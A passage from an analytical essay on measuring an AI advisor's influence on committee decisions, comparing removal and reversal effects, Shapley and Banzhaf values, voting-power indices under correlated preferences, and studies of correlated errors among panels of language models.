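The choice of comparison affects the advisor's calculated marginal contribution the most. In every row below, the same advisor recommends yes to the same committee, which then approves the proposal with probability 0.84.

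| Comparison | Question it answers | Probability of approval in the comparison | Effect of the yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | What does having the advisor change? | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Silent advisor | What does speaking on this proposal change? | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Random advice | What does this recommendation change, compared with a coin toss? | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Different advisor | What does choosing this advisor over another change? | 0.67 | 0.17 |
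| Reversed advice | How far could someone who controls the advice move the result? | 0.16 | 0.69 |

The comparison with no advisor gives the removal effect, which a board needs when deciding whether to keep the advisor. The figure of 0.50 assumes that without the advisor, the members would vote by their own opinions. If they would hire a consultant instead, the board should compare the advisor with the consultant.

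A silent advisor can still influence members, because they may read something into its silence. If the system normally warns them about bad deals, they may take silence as mild approval. In the table, each member treats silence as a yes and follows it one time in four. Under this assumption, the advisor's silent presence accounts for more than half of the removal effect.

Random advice works like a placebo, because the members hear a recommendation and respond as usual, but it comes from a coin flip. If the comparison is with a different advisor instead, the effect depends on how often the two advisors agree. If they agree with probability m and the members follow both equally readily, the effect of choosing one over the other is (1 − m)R, where R is the reversal effect. The table assumes that they agree three times out of four. If they agreed nine times out of ten, the effect would be only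 0.07, so the choice between two similar AI models may hardly matter even when the advisor's role has a lot of influence.

No advice and random advice give the same figure here only because the members' own opinions are fair coin tosses. Suppose instead that each member has a 65 per cent chance of favouring a proposal. The proposal then passes with probability 0.72 without advice, 0.92 if the advisor recommends yes and 0.25 if it recommends no. The removal effect is 0.20 for a yes and 0.47 for a no, while the comparison with random advice gives 0.34 for both. The two removal effects always add up to the reversal effect, because the probability without advice cancels out. The average removal effect is therefore half the reversal effect for an advisor that recommends yes and no equally often, whatever the members would have done alone. In this example, an advisor that recommended yes nine times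 out of ten would have an average removal effect of 0.23.

The removal and reversal effects also give different answers about credit for past decisions. Out of 100 proposals that the advisor recommends to the original committee, about 84 pass:

- 16 would have passed even if the advisor had opposed them;
- 34 would have passed without any advice, but the advisor could have stopped them;
- 34 passed only because of the advice.

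The removal effect counts only the last group, while the reversal effect also counts the 34 proposals that the advisor could have stopped. *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2008) discusses a similar choice for votes. It argues that if a no vote is an act of the same kind as a yes vote, one may consider what would have happened if a member who voted no had voted yes, but one may not if a no vote is merely the absence of action. In the paper's illustration, a man eats poisoned mushrooms and drinks wine that the poisoner forgot to poison. Drinking the wine didn't contribute to his death, although it would have if the poisoner had poisoned it too.

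The advisor also didn't argue for the opposite side, so the removal effect is the better measure of what it contributed to a particular decision. The reversal effect is the better measure of what it can do.

### When removing one advisor is misleading

A committee may hear several AI systems. Let v(S) be the probability that the proposal passes when the members hear the advisors in the set S, all of whom recommend yes. Suppose the advisors are two copies of the same model, and hearing the same argument twice persuades nobody further. Then v is 0.50 with neither copy and 0.84 with one or both. Removing one copy leaves v at 0.84, so each has a removal effect of zero, although together they raise the probability by 0.34.

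The opposite error occurs when two advisors affect the decision only if both report. One might check the law and the other the finances, and the members might ignore either report until they have both. Then v is 0.50 with neither advisor or only one, and 0.84 with both. Removing either advisor loses the whole gain, so each gets credit for 0.34, and the credits add up to twice what the pair achieved.

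The Shapley and Banzhaf values avoid both errors by averaging over the sets that an advisor could join. The formulas are the same as for voters, except that the players are now the advisors and v is a probability instead of 0 or 1. For the two copies, whichever comes first adds 0.34 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.17. More examples follow, all with a joint gain of 0.34:

| Advisors | Removing one of them | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each |
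|---|---|---|---|
| two, either is enough | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| two, both needed | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| three, any one is enough | 0 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| three, any two are enough | 0 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| three, all needed | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values don't show whether two advisors are redundant or complementary. This matters to a board deciding whether to cancel a contract, because it could drop one of two identical systems without losing anything, but dropping one of two complementary systems would make the other useless. The effects of removing each advisor separately do show the difference. With two advisors, a sum of these effects below their joint gain indicates redundancy, and a sum above it indicates complementarity. With more advisors, redundancy and complementarity can occur together and partly cancel out in the sum, so it is safer to remove advisors in groups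 as well as one at a time.

*Groups Can Make a Difference* (Beisbart 2008) gives the theoretical reason for testing groups. In one example, which Beisbart credits to G. Wilmers, five people vote by simple majority. They never split three to two, and the other twelve divisions are equally likely. No single voter is ever pivotal, yet it would be absurd to say that none of them has any influence. Beisbart therefore asks how often a voter can change the result together with one other person, with two others, and so on. In this example, any given pair could change it in six of the twelve divisions.

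For the two identical advisors, removing both reveals the full 0.34. But testing groups can mislead, because under Beisbart's definition any group that includes a critical group is itself critical. A system that nobody reads would thus form a critical pair with one that everybody follows. Two advisors count as redundant only if removing both has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

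### Averages over committees that will never exist

The two copies have Shapley values of 0.17 only because the average includes a committee with one copy. If the board always hears both, that committee doesn't exist. Neither the Shapley value nor the Banzhaf value rests on assumptions that describe a board with fixed contracts. The Shapley value assumes that an advisor is equally likely to join any number of the others, from none to all. The Banzhaf value assumes that each of the others is present with probability one half, independently of the rest.

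Averaging an advisor's marginal contribution over different sets of advisors is useful when the set really is uncertain, for example because systems go out of service or the board hasn't decided which ones to buy. If the analyst knows how likely each set is, those probabilities should replace the standard weights. An average is also useful for dividing a fee or the credit for a joint result, and the Shapley value suits this purpose because the individual values always add up to the total gain. To predict what will happen if it switches off one system tomorrow, a board needs the removal effect instead.

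The division of credit also depends on which systems count as separate advisors. Suppose two vendors, X and Y, supply identical systems, and X installs a second copy of its own. X's total Shapley value rises from 0.17 to 0.23, although the committee behaves as before. Its total Banzhaf value stays at 0.17, and a third copy would lower it. Copies under the same control should therefore count as one advisor.

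Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012), in *Crowd IQ*, used the Shapley value when the group's membership was uncertain. They took 138 British teenagers' answers to a 60-question intelligence test, combined them by majority vote, and scored the result as if one person had taken the test. Each participant's Shapley value was the average number of IQ points they added when they joined a random group of the others. More intelligent people generally added more, but the values of people with an IQ of 105 ranged from very high to negative. Someone who knows only what the group already knows adds nothing. Bachrach and colleagues recommend choosing the person with the highest value for a team whose other members are unknown. The participants answered separately, so the study can't show how much they would have contributed in a discussion.

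### Helping to cause a result without being decisive

All these methods give an advisor credit only if its presence would change some result. Arash Abizadeh thinks this is a mistake for votes. In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, he points out that if two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, both helped to kill them, although either shot would have been enough. Philosophers call such a result overdetermined. Likewise, nobody is pivotal in a unanimous vote under simple majority rule, but the members' votes surely caused the result.

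Abizadeh and Adrian Vetta therefore propose a measure that gives partial credit, which they develop in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021). It gives each member a score for each division of the votes:

- a pivotal member scores 1;
- a member on the losing side scores 0;
- any other member gets the average of their scores in the divisions that arise when one person on the winning side switches and the result stays the same.

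In a vote of three to nil, any of the three members could switch without changing the result. If B or C switches, A becomes pivotal and scores 1. If A switches, A is on the losing side and scores 0. A's average score is 2/3, whereas A scores 0 for this division on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. Averaged over all eight divisions, A's power is also 2/3, compared with 1/2 on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. In the committee of X, Y and Z, where a motion needs the votes of Z and either X or Y to pass, Z scores 2/3 in a unanimous no and the others score 1/3 each. In the published version, Abizadeh and Vetta (2024) also interpret the measure as the expected probability of being decisive on a random walk that starts from the actual division.

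*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) sets out five conditions for measuring the power of members with a veto. The recursive measure satisfies all five, while the Shapley-Shubik index fails two and the Penrose-Banzhaf measure fails four.

An advisor without a vote is a dummy and still gets zero. But the method becomes useful if we treat each advisor's recommendation as a vote and the joint gain as the result. The two identical advisors then score 1/2 each, because either would become decisive if the other dropped out. The two complementary advisors score 1 each, because both are already decisive. Multiplying these scores by the gain of 0.34 gives 0.17 for each redundant advisor and 0.34 for each complementary one. Unlike the removal effect, the method gives redundant advisors some credit, and unlike the Shapley value, it distinguishes them from complementary ones. The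 scores no longer always add up to the joint gain, so they are unsuitable for dividing a fee.

Felsenthal and Machover calculate partial credit differently. They measure a yes voter's responsibility for a proposal that passed by the share of winning coalitions in which that voter is pivotal. After a unanimous vote, each member gets 1/2 under majority rule and 1 under a unanimity rule. Two redundant advisors would get 1/3 each. Felsenthal and Machover insist on reporting these figures without converting them into shares of a total. They give the example of a shareholder whose share of the responsibility falls from 11/23 to 17/36 after he buys an extra vote and casts it for the same proposal.

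The main objection to Abizadeh's theory concerns its application to real voting patterns. Abizadeh argues that members of a permanent majority have more power than members of a permanent minority, because there is power in numbers. Ingham and Kolodny (*Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, 2023) accept partial credit for the sake of argument but reject this conclusion. In their example, 2,000,001 people always vote one way and 1,000,000 the other. If a minority voter switched and everyone else's vote stayed the same, that voter would join the winners and get almost exactly the same partial credit as they do. The majority voter has more power only if one assumes that whatever would have changed their vote would also have changed the other majority votes.

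Philosophers call reasoning "backtracking" when it changes the past to explain a hypothetical change in the present. Ingham and Kolodny give the example of a man who prays for rain only when the newspaper forecasts it. He has no power over the weather, but one could backtrack and say that if he hadn't prayed, the forecast must have been dry, so it probably wouldn't have rained.

Their criticism restricts how an advisor's contribution may be calculated, though it doesn't challenge the idea that redundant causes are causes. Suppose an AI recommends a deal whenever the accounts look good, and the members approve deals whenever the accounts look good. Someone who backtracks would reason that if the AI had recommended against a deal, the accounts would have been bad and the members would have refused. The AI would then seem to decide everything, even if no member ever read its recommendations.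 The comparison must therefore change the recommendation while holding the accounts and the members' earlier opinions fixed.

Ingham and Kolodny also doubt that political equality requires equal power of this kind. Suppose A, B and C always vote alike. If A then begins to judge independently while B and C still vote alike, A has less power than B or C, and it would be strange if equality gave A a reason to stop thinking independently. (They score a unanimous vote of three at 1/3 where the recursive measure gives 2/3, but correcting this doesn't change who has less power.) This is a good objection to using the measure to judge whether a democracy is fair, but it matters less for an AI advisor, where the aim is to find out who affects the decisions.

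### AI agents that judge each other's plans

Researchers already use Shapley values for AI agents that influence a decision without carrying it out. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of four language-model agents of different sizes on 753 search and coding tasks. For each task, every agent writes a short plan, and all four score every plan from 0 to 5. The system weighs these scores against the expected cost and lets one agent carry out its plan. It also stores the winning and losing plans in a shared memory, which the cheaper agents can use to improve their plans.

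To find an agent's Shapley value, Alazraki and colleagues compared how accurate the system was with different sets of agents. When they removed an agent, they removed it from all its roles at once, so that it could no longer bid, judge or add to the memory. By the end of the test, the smallest agent had carried out 5.3 per cent of the coding tasks, but its share of the total Shapley value ranged from 9 to 26 per cent, depending on the difficulty of the task. Alazraki and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's judging and its additions to the memory.

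Another explanation is possible, because the Shapley value also averages over systems that the researchers would never use. In one of these, the smallest agent carries out every task alone. On the easiest coding tasks, it is 92 per cent as accurate as the largest agent. If a system without any agents scores zero, this case accounts for about 22 percentage points of the smallest agent's 26 per cent share. All four agents have shares of around a quarter on the easiest tasks, as one would expect of agents that can replace each other, but the system wouldn't lose a quarter of its accuracy if one of them left.

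The results for the hardest coding tasks are more informative. With the memory, the smallest agent's share rises from zero to 9 per cent and the largest agent's falls from 66 to 30 per cent. But the memory also helps small agents win more bids, so even this change doesn't isolate the value of judging. Removing an agent only from the jury would isolate it. Alazraki and colleagues found that a smaller jury made the system perform worse, which is more direct evidence that judging matters.

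### Contribution to quality and power over the result

The Shapley values in *Crowd IQ* and the test of AI agents measure contributions to correct answers. If an agent's scores make the system choose one correct plan over another, its contribution in that case is zero, even though the agent determined who got the work. To measure its power over the choice, one would reverse its scores and count how often a different plan wins.

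Quality and power can differ widely. In the earlier example, three members are each right 60 per cent of the time alone and follow the advisor half the time. A correct recommendation raises the majority's probability of being right from 0.65 to 0.90, and an incorrect one lowers it to 0.22.

| How often the advisor is right | Probability that the majority is right | Contribution to quality | Reversal effect |
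|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.56 | −0.09 | 0.68 |
| 64 per cent | 0.65 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 90 per cent | 0.83 | +0.18 | 0.68 |

An incorrect recommendation harms the committee's decisions more than a correct one improves them, so the advisor has to be right about 64 per cent of the time to avoid doing harm overall. It could be more accurate than any single member and still make the committee's decisions slightly worse.

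Advice that never changes a decision can't make decisions better or worse. But advice can change many decisions without improving them overall, because it can make as many worse as it makes better. A board that checks only whether its decisions have improved would find no effect from the advisor that is right 64 per cent of the time, even though reversing the advisor's recommendations would change two decisions out of three.

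## Correcting for correlated preferences

Most of the calculations so far have treated each member's own opinion as a separate coin toss, independent of the other members' opinions and the advisor's recommendation. Members of a real committee read the same papers and often come from the same profession, so they tend to agree before any advice arrives. An AI advisor that has learned from similar material may agree with them too. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) point out in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* that power indices depend on statistical models of voting, although people often treat them as mathematical definitions. A model that leaves out correlation can make a member or an advisor look much more or much less powerful than they are.

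If two members each vote yes half the time and their votes have correlation c, they vote alike with probability (1 + c)/2. The correlation is 0 if they vote independently, 1 if they always agree, and −1 if they always disagree.

### Members who vote alike

In the committee of three, A is pivotal when B and C disagree. If B and C have a correlation of c, this happens with probability (1 − c)/2, so A's pivotality falls in a straight line from 1/2 to 0 as c rises from 0 to 1. A shared leaning towards yes also reduces it. If the members vote independently but each votes yes with probability p, A is pivotal with probability

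2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)².

*The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power* (Kaniovski, 2007) shows that, under simple majority with one vote each, the error in the Penrose-Banzhaf measure is linear in the members' common correlation and polynomial in the distance from one half of p, the probability that a member votes yes. If three members each follow an advisor half the time, their votes have a correlation of 0.25. Each member is then pivotal with probability 0.375, so the Penrose-Banzhaf value of 0.5 is a third too high.

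*Straffin meets Condorcet* (Kaniovski 2007) shows with numerical examples that members with equal votes can also have unequal power when some pairs of members are more correlated than others. Suppose A, B and C decide by majority. If A and B always vote alike and C votes independently, A and B are each still pivotal half the time and C never is. If A and B always vote against each other, C decides every result.

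Kaniovski and Das (2014), in *Measuring Voting Power in Games with Correlated Votes Using Bahadur's Parametrisation*, simulated all possible voting games with up to six players and found that both the Penrose-Banzhaf and the Shapley-Shubik measure tended to overestimate power when votes were positively correlated. But correlation can also make members more likely to be pivotal when the quota is high. On a board of 21 members that needs three quarters of the votes, each member is pivotal 1.5 per cent of the time if all vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. If they share an inclination in the way the Shapley-Shubik index assumes, each is pivotal 1/21 of the time, or 4.8 per cent. This is because correlation makes the share of yes votes vary more, so it is close to one half less often and close to three quarters more often.

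Pivotality can even fall to zero for everybody. *Voting power when voters' independence is not assumed*, a discussion note from a 2007 workshop at the London School of Economics, uses the five voters from Beisbart's argument about groups, who never split three to two. These are their twelve equally likely divisions:

| Yes votes | Number of divisions | Result | Members on the losing side |
|---|---|---|---|
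| 0 | 1 | fails | none |
| 1 | 5 | fails | one |
| 4 | 5 | passes | one |
| 5 | 1 | passes | none |

A member could change the result only if the other four split two to two, which never happens. The note suggests that the usual concept of power may be too individualistic for voters who don't act independently, rather than concluding that these voters are powerless.

At the same workshop, Kaniovski defended the standard definition in *Voting power as a probability when votes are not independent*. He defines voting power as the probability of casting a decisive vote, which depends on the opportunities that other people's votes create. In his view, other kinds of influence may indirectly increase or reduce voting power, but are not part of it. This is a reasonable definition of what a vote is worth on its own, and it correctly gives zero for the five members. But it doesn't explain what determines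 the results when every voter's power is zero.

An AI advisor could produce the pattern of votes in the table. Suppose the advisor recommends yes or no with equal probability, and either all five members follow it or exactly one defies it, with all six possibilities equally likely. The votes would then follow that pattern, and the advisor's reversal effect would be 1. But five members who read the same newspaper could produce the same pattern without any advisor.

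### Penrose's identity

Since pivotality can miss influence when votes are correlated, it is tempting to measure success instead. For a member who tosses a fair coin independently of everyone else, the two are equivalent. Let ψ be the probability that the member is pivotal. There are two cases:

- With probability ψ, the member is pivotal and the result always matches their vote.
- With probability 1 − ψ, the others have already settled the result, and the member's coin matches it half the time.

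The probability of success is therefore ψ + (1 − ψ)/2 = (1 + ψ)/2. Rearranging gives Penrose's identity:

ψ = 2 · success − 1.

The proof assumes only that this member's coin is fair and independent of the other votes, so the others can vote in any pattern. If B and C always agree and A tosses a coin, A's success rate is 1/2 and its pivotality is 0, as the identity requires, even though the eight divisions are no longer equally likely.

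The identity fails if the coin is unfair. Suppose A, B and C vote independently, each with a 90 per cent chance of voting yes. A is on the winning side 91 per cent of the time, so the identity would give a pivotality of 0.82. A's actual pivotality is 0.18, because B and C disagree only 18 per cent of the time.

The identity also fails if the member isn't independent. Each of the five voters above votes yes in six of the twelve divisions, so each is equally likely to vote yes or no. Each is on the losing side in only two of the twelve, a success rate of 5/6. The identity would give a pivotality of 2/3, but the true value is 0.

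In both examples, the success rate overstates the member's power. The discussion note gives an extreme case of a dummy who happens to want almost the same things as a dictator. The two have almost the same success rate, but only the dictator has influence. The advisor whose correct recommendations stay in a sealed envelope is in the same position as this dummy.

Pivotality still has a clear meaning for a member who is more likely to vote one way than the other, as long as the member votes independently of the others. The probability that a proposal passes is then ψp + b, where ψ is the member's pivotality, p is the member's probability of voting yes, and b is the probability that the proposal passes whatever the member does. Neither ψ nor b depends on p, so ψ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with p. In the example with 90 per cent, A's pivotality is 0.18, so raising p from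 0.9 to 1 would increase the chance of approval by 0.018, from 0.972 to 0.990. This calculation would not work if the other members' votes depended on A's, because a change in A's behaviour could then change theirs too.

### Influence and effect

There is another way to extend the idea of power to correlated votes. Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, distinguish a voter's influence, their word for pivotality, from the voter's effect:

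effect = P(passes, given that the voter votes yes) − P(passes, given that the voter votes no).

For independent voters, the effect equals pivotality. When votes are correlated, the two can differ, because learning how one person voted also gives information about how the others voted. If all members of a committee always vote the same way, each has a pivotality of 0 and an effect of 1. Each of the five voters who never split three to two has an effect of 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3.

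Penrose's identity also gave that 2/3 from their success rate. For anyone who votes yes half the time, the effect is always twice the success rate minus one, with or without independence. However, the effect can be read as influence only with independence.

The gap between influence and effect can be very large. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) illustrates this with a model called collective bias, which includes the shared inclination behind the Shapley-Shubik index. With that inclination, a member of a three-person committee has an influence of 1/3 and an effect of 2/3. In a committee of 101, the influence drops to about 0.01, but the effect is still about 0.5, because a yes from one member is good evidence that the others also favour the proposal.

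An effect can also be negative, unlike a probability of being pivotal. Häggström and colleagues give the examples of a voter who always backs the candidate trailing in the polls and a committee member who antagonises the other members. Their most useful comparison for measuring an advisor is between two agents without formal power, a dummy who always votes for the expected winner and an observer who has no vote but is likely to convince the committee's members. Both can have a large effect, although only the observer is influential in the ordinary sense. Häggström and colleagues conclude that "the uncertainty in interpreting effects as real 'influences' is genuine".

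The effect is nevertheless useful for predicting how well a committee will perform. Suppose one of two options is better, each voter chooses it with probability p greater than 1/2, and no voter has an effect greater than δ. Häggström and colleagues prove that a simple majority then chooses the better option with a probability of at least

1 − δp(1 − p)/(p − 1/2).

With p = 0.65 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.85, regardless of how the votes are correlated. If all members vote alike, δ is 1 and the formula gives no guarantee. The committee is then right 65 per cent of the time, however many members it has.

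### Following and shared opinions look the same

The advisor's effect on the committee is the probability that a proposal passes when the advisor recommends yes, minus the probability that it passes when the advisor recommends no. This difference is easy to calculate from minutes that include the recommendations, but it equals the reversal effect only if the recommendations are unrelated to what the members already thought.

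Consider two committees of three. In the first, each member follows the advisor half the time and otherwise tosses a coin. In the second, nobody reads the advice. But the members and the advisor study the same evidence, and each member reaches the advisor's opinion half the time because of it and otherwise tosses a coin. In both committees, each member votes as the advisor recommends 75 per cent of the time. The number of members on the advisor's side is distributed as follows:

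| Members who vote as the advisor recommends | Probability in either committee |
|---|---|
| three | 27/64 |
| two | 27/64 |
| one | 9/64 |
| none | 1/64 |

In both committees, the result agrees with the advisor in 54 of 64 cases, or 84 per cent, so the advisor's effect is 2 · 54/64 − 1 ≈ 0.69. The advisor's reversal effect is also 0.69 in the first committee, but it is 0 in the second, where no vote would change if the advisor changed its recommendation. The correlations between the members' votes are the same in both committees. A longer set of minutes would make the estimate of 84 per cent more precise but would not help to distinguish the two explanations.

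Mixtures of following and shared opinion are also possible. If a member follows with probability f and otherwise shares the advisor's opinion with probability s, the member votes as recommended with probability (1 + m)/2, where

m = f + (1 − f)s.

Only m can be worked out from the recommendations and votes. In the rows below, m is always 0.5, so all three committees produce the same minutes:

| Following rate f | Shared opinion s | Results that agree with the advisor | Removal effect | Reversal effect |
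|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 84 per cent | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 84 per cent | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 84 per cent | 0 | 0 |

To find f, the analyst needs either the members' opinions from before they heard the advice or recommendations that vary for reasons unrelated to those opinions, for example at random.

Agreement overstates the advisor's influence when members share its opinions and understates it when their opinions are opposed. Suppose a board asks its AI to argue against whatever the members seem to want, so that before the advice each member has only a 25 per cent chance of agreeing with the recommendation. If each member follows the advisor one time in three, each votes as recommended half the time. The board's results also match the recommendations half the time, the same rate as for a coin flip that nobody sees and that therefore has no influence. But if the advisor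 had reversed its recommendations, only 7 per cent of the results would have matched the original recommendations instead of 50 per cent, so the reversal effect is 0.43.

### How shared opinions change removal and reversal

The removal effect depends on how the members would have voted without the advisor. Suppose each member favours approval with probability 0.9 before hearing any advice and follows the advisor half the time.

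| Situation | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| No advisor | 0.97 |
| Advisor recommends yes | 0.99 |
| Advisor recommends no | 0.43 |

The removal effect of a yes is 0.02, while the reversal effect is 0.57. Of 100 proposals the advisor recommends, about 99 pass. About two of these pass only because of the advice, but the advisor could have stopped about 57 by recommending against them.

An analyst who assumed that the members would toss fair coins without the advisor would calculate the removal effect of a yes as 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, which is far too high. The correct figure is 0.02, but an analyst who knew this might wrongly conclude that the advisor hardly matters. The small removal effect is good evidence that the board would lose little by switching off an advisor that always recommends approval, but it doesn't show what would happen if an update made the same system more cautious,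 since a no lowers the probability of approval by 0.55.

Correlation among the members' opinions also changes the reversal effect, even if those opinions are unrelated to the advisor's. Suppose A, B and C always start with the same opinion, which is equally likely to be yes or no, and then decide independently whether to follow the advisor. When the advisor disagrees with them, it needs two followers to get its way. At a following rate of 0.5, two or more members follow half the time, so the reversal effect is 0.50 instead of 0.69. If two members always start on opposite sides, the effect rises to 0.75 because the advisor needs to persuade fewer members.

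Correlated preferences can greatly reduce the reversal effect in a large committee. With 101 members and a following rate of 0.2, independent opinions gave a reversal effect of 0.96. If all 101 start with the same opinion, about 20 follow the advisor and the rest outvote them, so the reversal effect is practically zero.

### Substitution when everybody agrees

Substitution measures are based on how much the result changes when one player is given another player's preferences. If all players have the same preferences, the substitution changes nothing, either for the player or for a dictator, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

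Görlach and Motz exclude this case with an assumption they call conflict of interest. Every player must strictly prefer the outcome if everyone shared that player's preferences to the outcome if everyone shared the preferences of at least one other player. When this assumption fails, they suggest assigning each of the N players a default power of either 0 or 1/N. For ordinary votes, they propose counting a pivotal member as 1 and any other member as 0, even if the committee is unanimous.

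None of the fixed defaults works well for an advisor. Suppose A, B, C and the advisor all favour a proposal. A default of 1/N gives the advisor a power of 1/4 even if nobody has opened its recommendation. A default of 0 gives it no power even if it could have stopped the proposal half the time. The more often people agree, the more the default matters. If the members' opinions are independent coin flips, they all agree with the advisor in one case out of eight. Setting those cases to zero lowers the average power of an advisor with a following rate of 0.5 from 0.69 to 0.63. If each member instead shares the advisor's opinion half the time and flips a coin otherwise, all four agree in 42 per cent of cases, so the default determines a large part of the average.

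Reversing the recommendation avoids the problem, because the opposite recommendation can be specified even when no player wants the opposite result. This applies the convention used in voting games to advice. The analyst still has to find out how the members would have responded to the reversed recommendation, which the advisor may never have given because it shares their opinion.

### Tests on real votes

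Kaniovski's *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory* tests the assumption that voters decide as if by independent coin tosses against decisions of the US Supreme Court under Chief Justices Warren and Rehnquist. It concludes that the evidence "overwhelmingly refutes" the assumption.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption that votes are independent coin flips on elections in the United States and Europe and rejected it. Under that assumption, the probability that one vote decides an election in a district of n voters is proportional to 1/√n. In the data, it was approximately proportional to 1/n. A vote in a district with 100 times as many voters as another is therefore about a hundredth as likely to be decisive, rather than a tenth as likely.

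Shared inclinations can explain this. When something such as the state of the economy moves many voters in the same direction, the vote share varies just as much in a large district as in a small one. In a large district, that variation covers more possible vote counts, so the chance of an exact tie is inversely proportional to the number of voters, n.

Correlated preferences affect how many votes each district's representative should have. Penrose's square-root rule gives larger districts more votes, but not in full proportion to their population. Gelman and colleagues argue that the standard indices overstate the power of voters in large districts, and that weights proportional to population are basically fair. Kaniovski proposes a modified square-root rule that accounts for both a district's size and how alike its voters are. The correct weights therefore depend on facts about the voters,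 which a formula based only on the voting rules leaves out.

LiquidFeedback, the German Pirate Party's online voting platform, gives a more detailed test because it recorded who voted for what. It used liquid democracy, and some "super-voters" collected many delegations. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals from August 2010 to November 2013.

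For each vote, they measured potential power, meaning whether a voter's weight was large enough to decide the result given everyone else's votes. They then tested how well several indices predicted it. The two standard indices understated the potential power of super-voters, which is the opposite of the usual bias under simple majority. Proposals typically needed two thirds of the votes, and members on average approved about 71 per cent of proposals, so results near the quota were more common than either index assumes.

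Kling and colleagues built new indices that include this tendency to approve. In the table, squared error measures how far the average predictions are from the observed potential power. Perplexity measures how poorly an index predicts who could decide each individual vote. Lower values are better for both.

| Index | Assumption about votes | Squared error | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose-Banzhaf | independent, yes and no equally likely | 1.320 | 297.9 |
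| Shapley-Shubik | shared inclination, yes and no equally likely | 0.903 | 78.6 |
| Beta | independent, mostly yes | 2.220 | 227.8 |
| Regression | independent, more yes votes from super-voters | 2.266 | 232.0 |
| Beta2 | shared inclination, mostly yes | 0.627 | 76.6 |

The beta2 index, which corrects for both correlation and the tendency to approve, did best. The beta index corrects only for the tendency to approve, and its average predictions were worse than those of the ordinary Penrose-Banzhaf measure. Independent voters who approve 72 per cent of proposals almost always produce a result close to two thirds, so the beta index predicts far too many close votes. Correcting one wrong assumption can make a measure worse if another remains. Kling and colleagues took the approval rates from the same voting history they used to test the indices, so the test doesn't show how well beta2 would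 work on another platform.

Kling and colleagues also measured exercised power, which is whether removing a voter would have changed the result. Potential power corresponds to reversing the voter's vote instead. On average, exercised power was about a third of potential power, and removing all delegations at once would have left 84.9 per cent of the results unchanged. The researchers infer that super-voters used their power wisely and held back from overturning majorities.

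Shared opinions would also explain these figures. If super-voters voted yes and no equally often and independently of the other voters, they would oppose the rest in about half the cases they could decide. A ratio of one third means that they agreed with the rest more often than that. They may have held back, as Kling and colleagues think, or they may have wanted what most people wanted. As with the advisor, we cannot tell which from the votes.

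### AI models that make the same mistakes

A board that consults several AI systems may hope that their errors are independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this with 28 language models. Each model had to approve or reject 1,557 items with known answers, in four tasks:

- deciding whether evidence supports a claim;
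- checking solutions to mathematical problems, half of them with a planted error;
- reviewing computer programs, 157 of the 357 with a fault;
- telling true answers from common misconceptions.

Each model judged every item four times, once at a setting that minimises random variation and three times at a setting that allows more of it. This produced 174,384 votes.

Li and Hai use a hidden score to describe how models' votes are correlated. Each model's score for an item has one part shared with the other models and one part of its own, and the model approves the item if the score falls below a cutoff. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between two models' scores, which is usually higher than the correlation between their votes. Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that didn't.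 When the same model judged an item repeatedly, the median latent correlation was 1.00, so taking the majority of three answers from one model was almost no better than asking it once.

If the correlation stays fixed, even an unlimited number of models cannot eliminate the errors. For models that are each right with probability p, the error rate of a very large majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

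where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this is 14 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single model. Independent models would bring it down to zero.

The same correlation reduces each model's voting power. In a committee of three models, a model is pivotal when the other two disagree. If each model is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, this happens in 32 per cent of votes. With a latent correlation of 0.6, it happens in 20 per cent.

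To test whether the correction works, Li and Hai estimated the correlations on half of the items and predicted the errors of various committees on the other half. Their measure of fit, R², was 0.967 with the full set of correlations and 0.840 under independence, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. They also let each method choose how many approvals a committee should require, given the relative cost of accepting a bad item and rejecting a good one. The average loss, on a scale where lower is better, was:

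| How the committee chose its threshold | Loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| Best threshold, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Most of the improvement came from taking costs into account. Correcting for correlation reduced the loss by a further 1.73 units, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.68 to 2.33. These estimates cover 28 models on four benchmarks. They exclude pairs in which a model approved or rejected almost everything, because the correlation cannot be estimated for those pairs. The models also judged the items without seeing each other's answers. If they could see them, as agents in some systems can, their votes might become even more correlated.

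A different study concerns what the users of such a panel see. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, use mathematical models and simulated advisors, with no data from real AI systems. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two advisors are on each side. For 14 advisors that are each right 70 per cent of the time, they simulated 400,000 questions at each of two latent correlations and compared the results with independence:

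| Latent correlation | Panels that visibly split | Equivalent number of independent advisors | Panels that are unanimously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 per cent | 14 | 1 in 20 million |
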